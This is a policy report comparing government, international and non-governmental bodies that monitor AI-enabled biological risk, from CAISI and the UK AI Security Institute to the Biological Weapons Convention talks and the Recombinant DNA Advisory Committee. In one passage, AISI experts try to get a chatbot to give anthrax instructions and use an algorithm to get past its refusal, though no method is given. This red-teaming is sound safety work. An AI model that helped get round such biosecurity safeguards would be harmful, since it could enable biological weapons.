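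The AI Action Plan calls for CAISI to hold meetings at least twice a year where federal agencies and researchers can share what they have learned about evaluating AI. NIST also runs an AI Consortium, to which Hopkins's centre belongs. These are the closest the United States has to a forum, but they deal with AI evaluation in general, and most of the agenda may concern risks other than biological ones.

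### The White House group on AI and biology

In July 2026 the US government promised that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) would set up a group of agencies to follow developments where biology and AI meet, including in silico research. The promise is one sentence in the twelve-page *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which mainly ends federal funding for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. The policy is dated 20 July, and the administration released it on 28 July, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

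The policy does not prohibit purely computational work, even if scientists use it to design new forms of biological agents, unless it involves an "entity of concern", broadly a country, institution or person that the government regards as a security risk. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make or modify an agent in a way that meets the policy's definition of dangerous research. For example, the ban does not cover a university team that uses a model to design a more transmissible virus on a computer, but it applies if the team then asks for federal money to build the virus.

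Drawing the line there makes sense because a design is still far from a physical agent and a ban would be hard to enforce on users of open tools. But the policy works through federal funding, which someone trying to build a weapon would not apply for. It also does not provide controls on DNA synthesis and laboratory access, which are the controls that matter once a harmful design is online.

The monitoring group is therefore the policy's only specific provision for the computational work that it exempts, and the government has said little about it. The policy does not name the group's members, give a date for its first meeting, or require it to report to anyone. It also does not give the group access to models or authority over their developers. The group's only task under the policy is to monitor, so Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*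 overstates its role by describing it as a new oversight body that will review how people use the technology.

The same document sets detailed requirements for another body, a board to review risky experiments. The board must be set up within 90 days, name its members and publish an annual report. The policy lists 13 fields of expertise for the board, including cybersecurity and ethics, but not AI. OSTP could have given the monitoring group a similar charter in a paragraph. Without one, the public may never learn whether the group has met or what it found.

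The group's findings could inform OSTP's review of the whole policy, which must take place at least every four years and consider new risks from advances in science and technology. The group could recommend that the government narrow or keep the exemption. Four years is a long time when lists of leading tools go out of date so quickly. OSTP can revise the policy sooner, but the group's findings would not oblige it to.

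The policy also does not specify how the group would work with TRAINS. Some agencies will presumably belong to both. A sensible arrangement would leave the testing of large models to TRAINS and have the OSTP group follow design tools and biological datasets, which get less attention. Both groups are made up of officials. Companies work with CAISI by agreement, not as members, and the policy mentions no role in the OSTP group for outside developers or biosecurity specialists.

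### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the British counterpart of CAISI. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, calls it the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the most advanced models. The government promised AISI another £120 million in October 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. Its staff include former OpenAI and Google employees, so it has some of the developers' knowledge without having the developers as members.

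*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times profile reprinted in The Star, describes four of the institute's experts trying to get a chatbot to give instructions for producing anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they used their own algorithm to try to get past the refusal. This kind of exercise tests a model's safeguards, but it does not show whether the instructions would be correct or whether a novice could use them. A monitoring body needs to test those things too, because a weak safeguard matters much less on a model with little knowledge of biology.

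The institute publishes more about its findings than NIST does in its announcements. In December 2025 it released a Frontier AI Trends Report, the first in an annual series on what advanced models can do. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), an implementation report for the year to July 2026, says a second edition will further assess what these models can do in biology. The government expects that edition to inform policy on the combined risks of AI and biology. An annual report suits ministers and the public, but it would be far too slow to serve as the only warning of a new capability.

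AISI has no more power over companies than CAISI does. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) explain that Britain created the institute to monitor risks but, unlike the EU, chose not to regulate the development of the most advanced models. Labour promised to introduce such regulation when it took office in 2024 but had not done so when the paper was written. The paper proposes a flexible regulator for the development of these models, along with defensive measures against the risks from biological design tools.

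The implementation report moved slightly closer to a law by including a plan to scope options for legislation, as soon as parliamentary time allowed, to reduce the dual-use risks of AI-enabled biology. Scoping is an early stage, and the Starmer government that made the plan left office later in 2026. For now, AISI can tell a minister that a model is dangerous, but there is no dedicated AI law that either could use to keep it off the market.

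### The Biosecurity Leadership Council

Britain has also had a body that closely resembles the one NTI wanted. The idea came out of an expert meeting at Oxford University in August 2019. In written evidence to a parliamentary inquiry, Nelson and colleagues recommended a Biosecurity Leadership Council as a central meeting point for everyone with a stake in the country's biosecurity. They also recommended a liaison between the biosciences and the security services, because the two had too little contact.

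In its 2023 Biological Security Strategy, the UK government promised a forum with the life sciences and biotechnology sectors. *New Council looks to put UK at forefront of responsible engineering biology* (Cozier, 2023) reported the first meeting in September 2023, a month before NTI published its own proposal.

The science minister chaired the council. Innovation News Network's *New Biosecurity Research Council will champion responsible engineering biology* lists members from DeepMind, the drug companies GSK and AstraZeneca, and the DNA sequencing equipment maker Oxford Nanopore. Other members came from King's College London, Cambridge University, an industry association and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which later helped RAND build its index of tools. The UK government's web page *UK Biosecurity Leadership Council* also names the director of the Roslin Institute, an animal research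 centre, and the chief strategy officer of the Wellcome Trust, a large funder of medical research.

This is a good mix of members. DeepMind could explain what its models would soon be able to do, specialists from the think tank and the universities could say which of those abilities mattered for security, and GSK could object if a proposed safeguard would slow drug research. But there is a gap in the coverage of academic tools. Both universities on the list do biological research, but none of the published descriptions mentions the small groups that write and share much of the open software.

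The council's first task was to advise on how to govern DNA-based technology. The UK government said members would also help ministers and officials understand how scientists were using AI, what the risks were, and how to reduce them in practice. It described the arrangement as a permanent two-way feedback loop that would also contribute to its horizon scanning. The council had no testing role and no legal powers. But a minister chaired it, so someone able to change policy heard the advice directly, whereas many expert committees have to send a report and wait for a reply.

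It is unclear whether the council still meets. The 2026 implementation report covers the government's biosecurity work in detail but does not mention the council. It does mention a Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel, chaired by Lord Vallance, who became science minister in 2024. The panel, which had just taken on a second cohort of outside experts, helps develop policy and informs horizon scanning. These tasks are so similar to the council's that the panel may have replaced it, although the government does not call the panel a successor.

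The same report lists a "coordinated and strategic approach to industry and external engagement for biological security" as a goal for the coming year. Nearly three years after the council first met, the government evidently thought it still lacked one. A forum that depends on one strategy and one minister's interest can lapse without anyone deciding to close it, and outsiders may not notice if it never had to publish anything.

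### The AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which it called the world's first organisation dedicated to the subject. The Lab is part of a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative. According to WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), £100 million is for the Lab and £65 million is for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and treatments.

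The St Kitts Nevis Observer carries what appears to be the government's own description of the Lab, which will be an independent non-profit organisation with some of the autonomy of AISI. Its scientific advisory committee will draw members from universities, industry and charities. The Lab will work with the country's health security, animal health and defence laboratories, and will initially aim to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments.

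The Lab mainly builds defences. Its announcement also mentions detection and surveillance, but of disease. A programme of that kind might find an unusual virus in hospital samples, whereas AISI studies what a model could help somebody do before any outbreak happens. Both are useful. A good detection system would help whether a pathogen came from nature, an accident or an attack, but a minister could not use it to judge whether this year's models are more dangerous than last year's.

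Press accounts have blurred the difference. Hindustan Times, for example, says the Lab also aims to make sure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. The Lab's published mission includes research on risks from AI, so it may move in that direction, but its stated initial work does not include testing models for misuse. Eastern Eye noted that many details of the Lab's remit had yet to emerge.

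Companies have promised the Lab more than the government has. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits and technical support. If provided in full, these contributions would make up two-thirds of the Lab's £300 million. Both companies will also give the Lab trusted access to their models. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research, and Basecamp Research, a London company, will provide its biological AI models and expertise.

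OpenAI and Anthropic provide their support largely as credits, which the Lab can spend only on their own products. Because the companies set the prices, the support may cost them well under £200 million. The credits will also give the Lab's scientists a strong reason to build their systems around the two companies' models, even where a competitor's model or an open one would work better. After a few years, switching could be expensive.

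How much Anthropic's support affects the Lab's independence depends on what the Lab does. If it uses Claude to help design a vaccine, laboratory and clinical tests will show whether the vaccine works, regardless of that support. But if the government later asked the Lab to judge whether Claude was safe, the Lab would be reporting on a company that could decline to renew its credits or access. Anthropic and the government already have close ties. Matt Clifford, who welcomed the Lab on Anthropic's behalf, used to advise the Prime Minister on AI. The simplest protection is to leave model testing with AISI, fund the Lab mainly with public money, and have proper conflict-of-interest rules.

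According to Reid, these announcements fit a pattern in which Britain keeps setting up institutions outside its existing departments to study, monitor and use AI. New bodies can hire specialists quickly and avoid old habits, but they also split up work on the subject. A developer of biological tools might now deal with AISI about testing, the Lab about research and the advisory panel about policy, and no published document makes any of them responsible for combining the answers.

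### The European Union

The European Union gives its monitors much stronger legal powers than Britain or the United States does. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm to areas such as public health or security, must evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act's preamble lists lower barriers to biological weapons among the possible harms. Companies that sign the Act's code of practice also agree to assess biological risk and to send the AI Office a report on each of these models.

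A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts supports the office. Its most important tool is the qualified alert in Article 90, which the panel can send to the office if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert sets out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model, and examine its source code if necessary. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

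The panel therefore has a formal route from a scientific concern to a binding decision, which none of the American or British bodies has. An alert allows the Commission to investigate but does not compel it to. Article 90 doesn't require anyone to publish an alert, so the absence of a public alert could mean that the experts are satisfied or that they are dealing with a problem in private.

The system is less suited to biology than to chatbots. The Act requires panel members to have expertise in AI but reserves no seats for biologists. Members must also be independent of AI providers, which protects their judgement but excludes current developers. The Act's separate advisory forum includes industry, but it covers the whole law, from recruitment software to medical devices.

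Biological design tools may fall entirely outside the stricter rules in the EU's AI Act. The Act exempts models built solely for scientific research, and its rules on systemic risk apply only to general-purpose models, which may not include a model trained only on DNA. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and Evo 2, a DNA model, used less than a quarter of that. An alert from the Act's scientific panel can bring a smaller model under the stricter rules, but only if the model counts as general-purpose. The panel might therefore have no legal basis for an alert about a specialised protein or genome tool.

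### China

China deals with AI risk and biological risk in separate systems. Its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and a second version in 2025. The framework warns that AI could help people without expertise design or obtain biological weapons. The second version also sets out how to grade an AI system's risk, based on where people use it, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. The framework is guidance for companies and regulators and is not legally binding.

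China's Biosecurity Law, which took effect in April 2021, set up a national coordination mechanism under the country's central national security leadership. The ministries for health, agriculture, science and foreign affairs take part, along with the military, and a committee of experts advises them. The law divides biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk, and scientists need approval or registration for high- and medium-risk work. It also calls for a system to monitor biological risks and lets government departments publish warnings about major ones.

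In principle, this gives Chinese officials more control over laboratories than most governments have. But TC260's framework grades AI systems, while the Biosecurity Law grades research projects, and a biological design tool is partly both. Such a tool could look minor as an AI system because few people use it, and could also avoid attention as biological research because nobody has worked with a living organism. Someone would have to compare both grades to notice the problem, and neither the framework nor the law sets up a regular meeting where AI developers and biosecurity experts would do so. The ministries may well discuss such tools in private, but outsiders have little evidence either way.

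### How the bodies compare

The table sets out the answers for each body. "No power" means that it cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

| Body | Who sits on it | Access | What it produces | Power | Publicly known results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and TRAINS (US) | Officials from more than ten agencies | Unreleased models, if companies agree | Tests, risk assessments, red-teaming | No power | No biological findings in NIST's announcements |
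| OSTP group (US) | Officials, not named in the policy | None specified | None specified | No power | No duty to report |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Government staff, some from AI companies | Models, if companies agree | Evaluations and an annual report | No power | Trends report of December 2025 |
| Biosecurity Leadership Council (UK) | Science minister, companies, universities, a think tank | What members choose to share | Advice to ministers | No power, but a minister in the chair | First meeting in 2023; current status unclear |
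| AI Biosecurity Lab (UK) | Independent non-profit; advisory committee to follow | Trusted access to partners' models | Detection tools, help with vaccines and treatments | No power | None yet, as it is new |
| AI Office and scientific panel (EU) | Commission staff and up to 60 independent experts | Company reports; can demand documents and model access | Alerts, advice, evaluations | Can restrict or recall models and impose fines | No duty in Article 90 to publish alerts |
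| Coordination mechanism and expert committee (China) | Ministries, the military and advisers | Through ministries' oversight of laboratories | Policy coordination, risk monitoring | Approval of riskier laboratory research | Law provides for public warnings |

Only the Biosecurity Leadership Council clearly had both biosecurity experts and tool developers as members. The advisory panel that may have replaced it could also include both, depending on whom the government appoints. The AI Biosecurity Lab will have the two groups work together on projects, but to build defences. CAISI and AISI deal with companies through testing arrangements, and the EU panel admits only people who are independent of those companies.

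The bodies with the best access to models therefore don't have the widest membership, and members of the panel with the strongest legal powers need not know any biology. Britain could most easily combine model access with wider membership, because AISI and the advisory panel already exist within the same government. If AISI regularly briefed vetted members of the panel on its biological results, tool developers and biosecurity specialists could discuss the same evidence, and the panel could pass their advice to a minister.

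## What do international and non-governmental forums add?

Government bodies seldom admit experts from rival countries, and the EU's scientific panel also excludes people who work for AI providers. International and non-governmental forums can invite both. NTI runs a forum on AI and biology, which includes a newer working group on testing methods. INHR runs an unofficial dialogue that has produced recommendations for governments. The Biological Weapons Convention could provide another forum if its members agree on the rules. None of these has power over AI companies, so their value depends on what members learn from one another and whether governments use it.

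### The AIxBio Global Forum

NTI held the first meeting online on 10 and 11 April 2024, six months after its report proposed the forum. According to NTI, more than 25 specialists and policymakers attended, including representatives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and international institutions, and experts from China, India, Nigeria, Britain and the United States. They supported the forum because no global platform for the subject existed, and they wanted countries without advanced AI to take part. One participant said the benefits of AI would take investment but "the risks will come for free". Without such a forum, a country that cannot afford its own testing institute has few ways to learn what the newest models can do in biology.

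Two working groups met for the first time that autumn, with more than 50 experts between them. One covers horizon scanning, risk assessment and evaluations. The other covers safeguards for biological design tools. Teran describes one of its projects, a standard way to record how someone used a tool to produce a design. A company that receives a DNA order could then learn something about what the customer was trying to make, instead of relying on how closely the sequence resembles a known pathogen or toxin. The project needs both industries because the tool's developer has to create the record and the DNA company has to be able to read it.

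The forum now has more than 25 members. NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* names those who have agreed to it, including people from Google DeepMind, the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, RAND, Tianjin University and the Indian Institute of Science. None of the named members is from a ministry or a regulator. The closest to government is a member from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds research for the British government. The unnamed members may include officials, since NTI says that policymakers belong. But unlike Britain's Biosecurity Leadership Council, which a minister chaired, the forum has no minister as its chair, so someone has to take its advice to a government.

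In 2025 the forum published NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, which more than 35 experts had signed at its launch and which now has 43 signatories. They include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the geneticist George Church, Anjali Gopal of Anthropic, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. David Relman, who told the Financial Times that scientists had not agreed on the level of risk, also signed. The statement warns that, without sufficient safeguards, someone might within a few years be able to design and release a pathogen more dangerous than any in nature, though it calls the timing uncertain. It also warns that AI could weaken defences, for example by helping someone get round synthesis screening.

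The signatories asked governments, industry and others to work together on safeguards but did not say which ones. The specific requests are NTI's own, and they appear in the accompanying announcement, NTI's *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*:

- Governments and private funders should invest in safeguards for biological AI tools, guided by a comprehensive research agenda.
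- Organisations that fund the life sciences should reward responsible development and consider biosecurity when they decide on grants.
- Governments should promote good practice through guidelines, regulations and financial incentives as it emerges.

These requests are reasonable, but they don't specify funding amounts, deadlines or responsible agencies, so a government could claim to have met all three requests with a small grant programme and a voluntary guideline.

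There is little evidence that any government has acted on the forum's advice. NTI's *A Call to Action* (2025) describes a lunchtime event in Geneva that year at which NTI presented the statement to diplomats. In its list of the forum's activities, NTI includes meetings, horizon scans, the statement and a submission to the US government about its AI Action Plan, but names no government that adopted a recommendation. Some governments have since moved in the direction the forum wanted. The United States has promised a group to monitor AI and biology, and Britain plans to scope legislation on AI-enabled biology. But the National Academies and others were making similar proposals, and officials rarely record where an idea came from, so the forum may have had more influence than the record shows, or almost none.

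The forum's clearest advantage over a state body is its membership. An Anthropic employee and a scientist from the Chinese Academy of Sciences put their names to the same account of the danger, which would be difficult to arrange through either government. NTI can also publish without waiting for official clearance. But the forum has no right to see unreleased models, has no secure way to receive classified information, and cannot make developers answer questions. Its international membership makes receiving such information even harder, because few governments would share sensitive test results with a group that includes a rival's scientists.

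### Agreeing on what a test shows

In 2026 NTI and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in China and Singapore, set up a working group that avoids secret information. Its members come from organisations in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States that test what AI models can do in biology. NTI says developers increasingly use such tests to decide on safeguards and access, but evaluators' methods and reporting differ between countries.

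NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) notes that a model may score differently when the evaluator sets its reasoning effort to "high" instead of "max", and that evaluators do not always report the setting. Two institutes could therefore publish conflicting results for the same model, and officials might think the institutes disagreed about how dangerous it was. The group plans a shared template for reporting such details, along with a common set of terms and a list of research priorities.

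The group also wants to make clear what each kind of test can establish. A low score on a capability test is reassuring only if the test could have detected the capability and the evaluators tried hard to bring it out. A safeguard test shows whether the safeguards hold under the conditions tested, but it does not show that the underlying model lacks dangerous knowledge. To conclude that the risk has changed, officials need a threat model, which specifies who might misuse the system, in what setting and by what steps. They also need evidence that AI removes a real obstacle at one of those steps or makes the harm worse.

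The most promising item in the plan is an exercise in which participants decide what they would do about safeguards or release in response to the same finding, then trace any disagreement to its source. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, which left a wide range of possible success rates, would be a good finding to use. One participant might expect a success rate at the low end and another at the high end, or both might accept the whole range but disagree about how much risk is tolerable. More research could settle the first disagreement, but the second requires a political choice.

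Participants may discuss only information that is lawfully public, and they may not share exact prompts, ways around safeguards or unpublished results. They also meet under the Chatham House Rule, so nobody may attribute a remark to a person or an organisation. These limits presumably make it easier for Chinese and American evaluators to attend without breaking their own countries' laws. However, the group cannot explain why two results conflict if the explanation depends on unpublished information.

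NTI does not publish the group's membership, so outsiders cannot tell whether government testers such as CAISI or AISI take part. Because the group will not certify models or run tests itself, its influence will depend largely on the template. CAISI and AISI could adopt it without a treaty or new law, and it would be easy to check whether they had.

### Unofficial diplomacy

INHR, an American organisation with a Geneva branch, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, run a dialogue that is closer to diplomacy. It mainly concerns the safety of military AI, and its participants include retired generals, diplomats and technical experts from 13 countries, including China, Russia and the United States. Specialists call such meetings Track II, because the participants often know their governments' thinking but do not speak for them. Brookings, another Washington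 think tank, has long run a Track II dialogue with Tsinghua University. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes that dialogue's survival to "mutual interest, not mutual trust" and reports that it has explored issues before governments had fully developed their positions.

INHR's dialogue set up a working group on AI and biology in May 2024. The group met through 2025 in Geneva, in Shanghai and online, and produced 20 recommendations, published as INHR/CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks*. They cover only harms that could have a global impact, a narrow focus similar to the one Hopkins wants for CAISI. Fifteen organisations endorsed them, including Tianjin University's biosecurity centre, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the United Services Institution of India. A version INHR/CNAS submitted to a UN meeting in December 2025 also lists St Petersburg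 State University. As a matter of policy, CNAS does not endorse such documents.

Several of the recommendations are specific enough to use. Governments should be able to attack-test both general-purpose and biological models, and to fix the weaknesses they find. If confirming a danger in the laboratory would mean making something dangerous, testers should develop safe substitutes instead. They should also assess models together with the robots and software connected to them. The recommendation on regulating open models, the hardest question, is vague. Governments should only consider when regulation "might be appropriate". This may have been the strongest wording that Chinese, American and Indian organisations would all sign.

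Perhaps the most practical recommendation is that each government name one agency as its technical contact on AI and biology, for its own departments and for other countries. This would cost little. In Britain, separate bodies handle testing, research and policy advice, so a foreign official with an urgent warning might not know whom to call.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The ban applies to any biological agent or toxin that a state does not hold for a permitted purpose, including any designed with AI. But the Convention has no inspectors, and no standing scientific body to advise its members on how AI is changing the threat.

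In 2022 the treaty's five-yearly Review Conference decided to develop two mechanisms, one for science and technology and one to support international cooperation and assistance, and asked a Working Group of member states to recommend how to set them up. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes the planned science body as a hybrid of an open group, in which experts from every member state could take part, and a smaller Reporting Committee that would concentrate on technical work. Temporary working groups would study particular topics.

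Scientists have already rehearsed this with AI as the subject. In February 2024 a network of national academies brought 38 people from 32 countries to Trieste to act as the smaller committee. InterAcademy Partnership's *Proof of Concept Meeting on a BWC Scientific Advisory Body* (2024) reports that they identified AI-enabled protein design as immediately relevant to the treaty and suggested a temporary working group to study it. They also wanted AI to be reviewed continuously, possibly as a standing item on the science body's agenda. They did this in two days, but their task was easier than that of diplomats because the organisers chose them, they did not try to write recommendations, and no government had to accept the outcome. One rapporteur came from the Pasteur Institute of Iran, and Iran's government has since been one of the main objectors in the official talks.

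Those talks have gone slowly. The Review Conference encouraged the Working Group to finish by the end of 2025, if possible, but it did not. The Working Group had a draft by October of that year, the *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), and delegates have been revising it since. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), one of Richard Guthrie's independent reports on the sessions, says that delegates had accepted about 75 per cent of the text, formally or informally, by the end of their February session. They also agreed that the Reporting Committee should have up to 25 members. By late August the accepted share had reached 93.5 per cent, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

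That figure makes agreement look closer than it is. Delegates accept each paragraph of the report provisionally, and no part of it binds them unless they agree on the whole. On the first day of the August session, several delegations declined to confirm paragraphs they had accepted in informal talks. The remaining text also contains some of the hardest disputes.

The Working Group decides by consensus, so one delegation can block the report. Most delegations broadly support its direction, but Iran and Russia have objected in recent sessions. The United States has also stood alone on some points, including in August, when it would not accept wording on geographical and gender balance among the scientific experts. The science body is part of a package with the cooperation mechanism and other measures, so a dispute over sanctions or export licences could block it even if delegates agreed on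 every detail of scientific advice.

Delegates also disagree about how much consensus the science body itself should need. Some want its experts to agree on their reports, though many of these delegates would accept a report that set out differing views. Allowing for disagreement matters for AI because the experts NTI consulted were divided over models that generate genomes, and a committee that could report only unanimous findings might have had to leave the subject out.

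The rules for starting a new study could cause longer delays. Under the draft that delegates discussed in February, the head of the science body could propose a temporary working group, which would go ahead unless a member state objected, so one government could block a study of AI by this route. Some delegations wanted only the Review Conference to create such groups, which could mean waiting up to five years. In August, delegates agreed that the open group would report to member states every year, but they had still not settled how far the annual meeting of member states could take decisions between Review Conferences.

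The Working Group has one more session, from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the Review Conference is due to consider its report in 2027. The chair has warned that parts of the package may have to take effect immediately at that conference, because the following one is not until 2032. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic but said that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have begun to wonder whether another forum would work better.

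### How the chemical weapons treaty does it

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 provides for a Scientific Advisory Board to advise the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its 25 members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. The proposed committee for biological weapons would be about the same size, and its experts would also serve as individuals. The main difference is that the chemical board already exists, and the Director-General can set up a temporary working group in consultation with it without first needing a consensus of member states.

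The board recommended a working group on AI, and the Director-General established one from 1 January 2025 (OPCW, 2025). The group asked what AI had newly made possible, where its limits were, and what risks and signs of misuse to look for (OPCW, 2026). It held its second meeting in Shanghai in June 2025 (OPCW, *Summary of the Second Meeting*, 2025), and its final report appeared in March 2026, about 15 months after its mandate began. Over the same period, diplomats in the biological weapons talks were still negotiating how their experts would meet.

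The chemical group was able to work despite political rivalry. It met in China, and its four subgroups had leaders from Australia, South Korea, South Africa and Austria. This suggests that the problem in the biological weapons talks is less getting scientists from different countries to cooperate than getting every government to approve the arrangement beforehand. However, the OPCW's work is only a partial substitute, because its treaty covers toxins and other poisonous chemicals but not viruses or bacteria, the main concern in preventing a pandemic.

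### The case for acting internationally, and against waiting

The strongest reason for international monitoring is that open tools cross borders. If Britain restricted one, people could still download a copy from a server abroad. Jack Goldsmith, a specialist in AI governance at the University of Technology Sydney, argues that this risk belongs to no single state and gives China and the United States a shared interest in reducing it. In *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, he says the US government should monitor online communities for work on harmful models and should not rule out exchanging intelligence with China.

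Rival governments share an interest here, but intelligence is probably the hardest thing for them to exchange, because a warning can reveal how a government obtained the information. Test results are also sensitive, because a precise warning about what a model can do could itself be an information hazard. Methods, definitions and contact details are much easier to share, and existing forums have sensibly concentrated on these.

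Rivalry can also stop official talks. In May 2026, the American and Chinese presidents agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI, which would end a two-year freeze, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. INHR's working group on biology met during that freeze. Unofficial forums are therefore most valuable when governments are not speaking to each other, though that is also when governments may be least willing to act on the forums' recommendations.

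Waiting for a treaty body would be a mistake even if the December session succeeds. The science mechanism's first report will come at least five years after the decision to develop the mechanism, and RAND's list of leading tools might change completely two or three times in that period. A government can support the treaty talks and join the informal groups while it builds its own monitoring. That monitoring would also help the new treaty body, whose 25 part-time experts are unlikely to test models themselves and would depend on information from governments and companies.

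## What do earlier expert bodies teach?

Diplomats are still designing a scientific body for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States has used expert bodies to manage risky technology for half a century. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee wrote safety rules for genetic engineering and then helped relax them. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity has advised officials on research that could be misused. In aviation, companies and their regulator study safety data together, and many people want AI developers to do something similar.

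### The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. When the technique was new, some of them feared that a modified bacterium might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. NIH set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) in 1974 to advise its director and write safety guidelines. The committee finished a draft in December 1975, and NIH issued the guidelines in June 1976 after a public hearing. They matched the level of containment to the supposed danger of each experiment and banned some experiments.

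Donald Fredrickson, who ran NIH at the time, later wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that it was clear within six months that the guidelines needed revision. Molecular biologists had written them with too little help from experts on infection, who knew how unlikely it was that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could cause an epidemic. NIH had promised frequent revisions but had not set a procedure for making them.

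The RAC began work on new guidelines in January 1977 and delivered them that September, but they took effect only on 2 January 1979. The intervening period included two rounds of hearings, a review by the health department's lawyers and a dispute over whether NIH had properly assessed the environmental impact. Opponents filed two lawsuits in May 1977, one to stop a study that would have helped measure the risk. For 30 months the rules were, in Fredrickson's words, "practically frozen" while the science advanced.

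The 1979 guidelines fixed the main fault by including a procedure for continuous revision, and also allowed for their own abolition. NIH then revised them about every three months for the next few years. It exempted many experiments it now judged harmless, lowered the containment required for others and returned some decisions to research institutions. By 1982, according to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, laboratory work with recombinant DNA had proved generally safe. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* attributes the looser rules to a better understanding of the risks.

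The committee gained more public members just as the rules became looser. It began as a group of scientists, but in 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, required a broader membership and took over appointments from the NIH director. Fredrickson says the department's detailed legal review added only a few weeks, and that afterwards even the fiercest critics could not claim that NIH had failed to consult the public. He was defending his own agency, but the argument is persuasive. People are more likely to trust a decision to relax a rule if some of those who made it have no experiments of their own.

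NIH could impose the guidelines only on research it funded. Johnson (1982) reported in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that other federal research agencies had adopted them and that most companies had decided to comply voluntarily. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978, and the threat of legislation probably encouraged companies to cooperate. NIH's limited power to keep commercial information given to the RAC secret was one obstacle to their cooperation.

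Its main sanction was also financial. In 1980 an American researcher carried out the first gene transfer experiments on people, in Italy and Israel. The Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014) records that he was later censured for misleading regulators and barred from NIH funding.

Once laboratory work had become routine, the RAC turned to gene therapy, which treats patients by altering their genes. It reviewed its first proposed trial in 1989. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already had legal authority to approve such trials, so researchers faced two federal reviews. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) proposed to abolish the 25-member RAC and replace it with a committee of six to ten people. The RAC survived, and a patient's death in 1999 brought closer scrutiny of gene therapy.

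*How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* (Finch and Gostin, 2026) explains how the RAC's role shrank. An expert committee concluded that many trials were no longer novel enough to need public review. NIH narrowed the criteria for RAC review in 2016, and only about 1 per cent of trials went to the RAC after that. In 2019, NIH stopped using the RAC to review trials. Gostin chaired the expert committee, so he is partly assessing his own advice. Still, the change made sense for safety reviews, because the FDA and local committees continued to do them.

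It made less sense for the wider questions that the RAC had debated in public. NIH created a successor panel to discuss new biotechnologies, but it met only about twice a year and had few resources. In May 2025 its members learned that the government was closing it. At the last meeting, in September, the NIH director promised that public discussion would continue through "alternative avenues", which he did not clearly identify. No other body clearly took over the panel's work, unlike the RAC's safety reviews, which had gone to other bodies.

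The RAC's history supports starting with cautious rules, provided there is a working procedure for loosening them. But a forum on AI would find it harder to know when to loosen its rules. Many laboratories used the same few strains of bacteria for years without causing an outbreak, which was evidence that accidents were unlikely. A few years without a biological attack would be much weaker evidence that the risk is low, since attacks are rare anyway. Developers also keep replacing their AI models, whereas the bacteria stayed much the same, so the forum would need fresh evidence for each new one.

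### The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) deals with deliberate misuse as well as accidents, so its subject is closer to AI-enabled biological risk. It arose from the fear of bioterrorism that followed the anthrax letters of 2001. The 2004 Fink report, by a National Academies panel under the geneticist Gerald Fink, identified seven kinds of experiment that deserved close scrutiny, such as making a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen more virulent. It also recommended a national advisory board, and the government set up the NSABB as a result, according to the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025).

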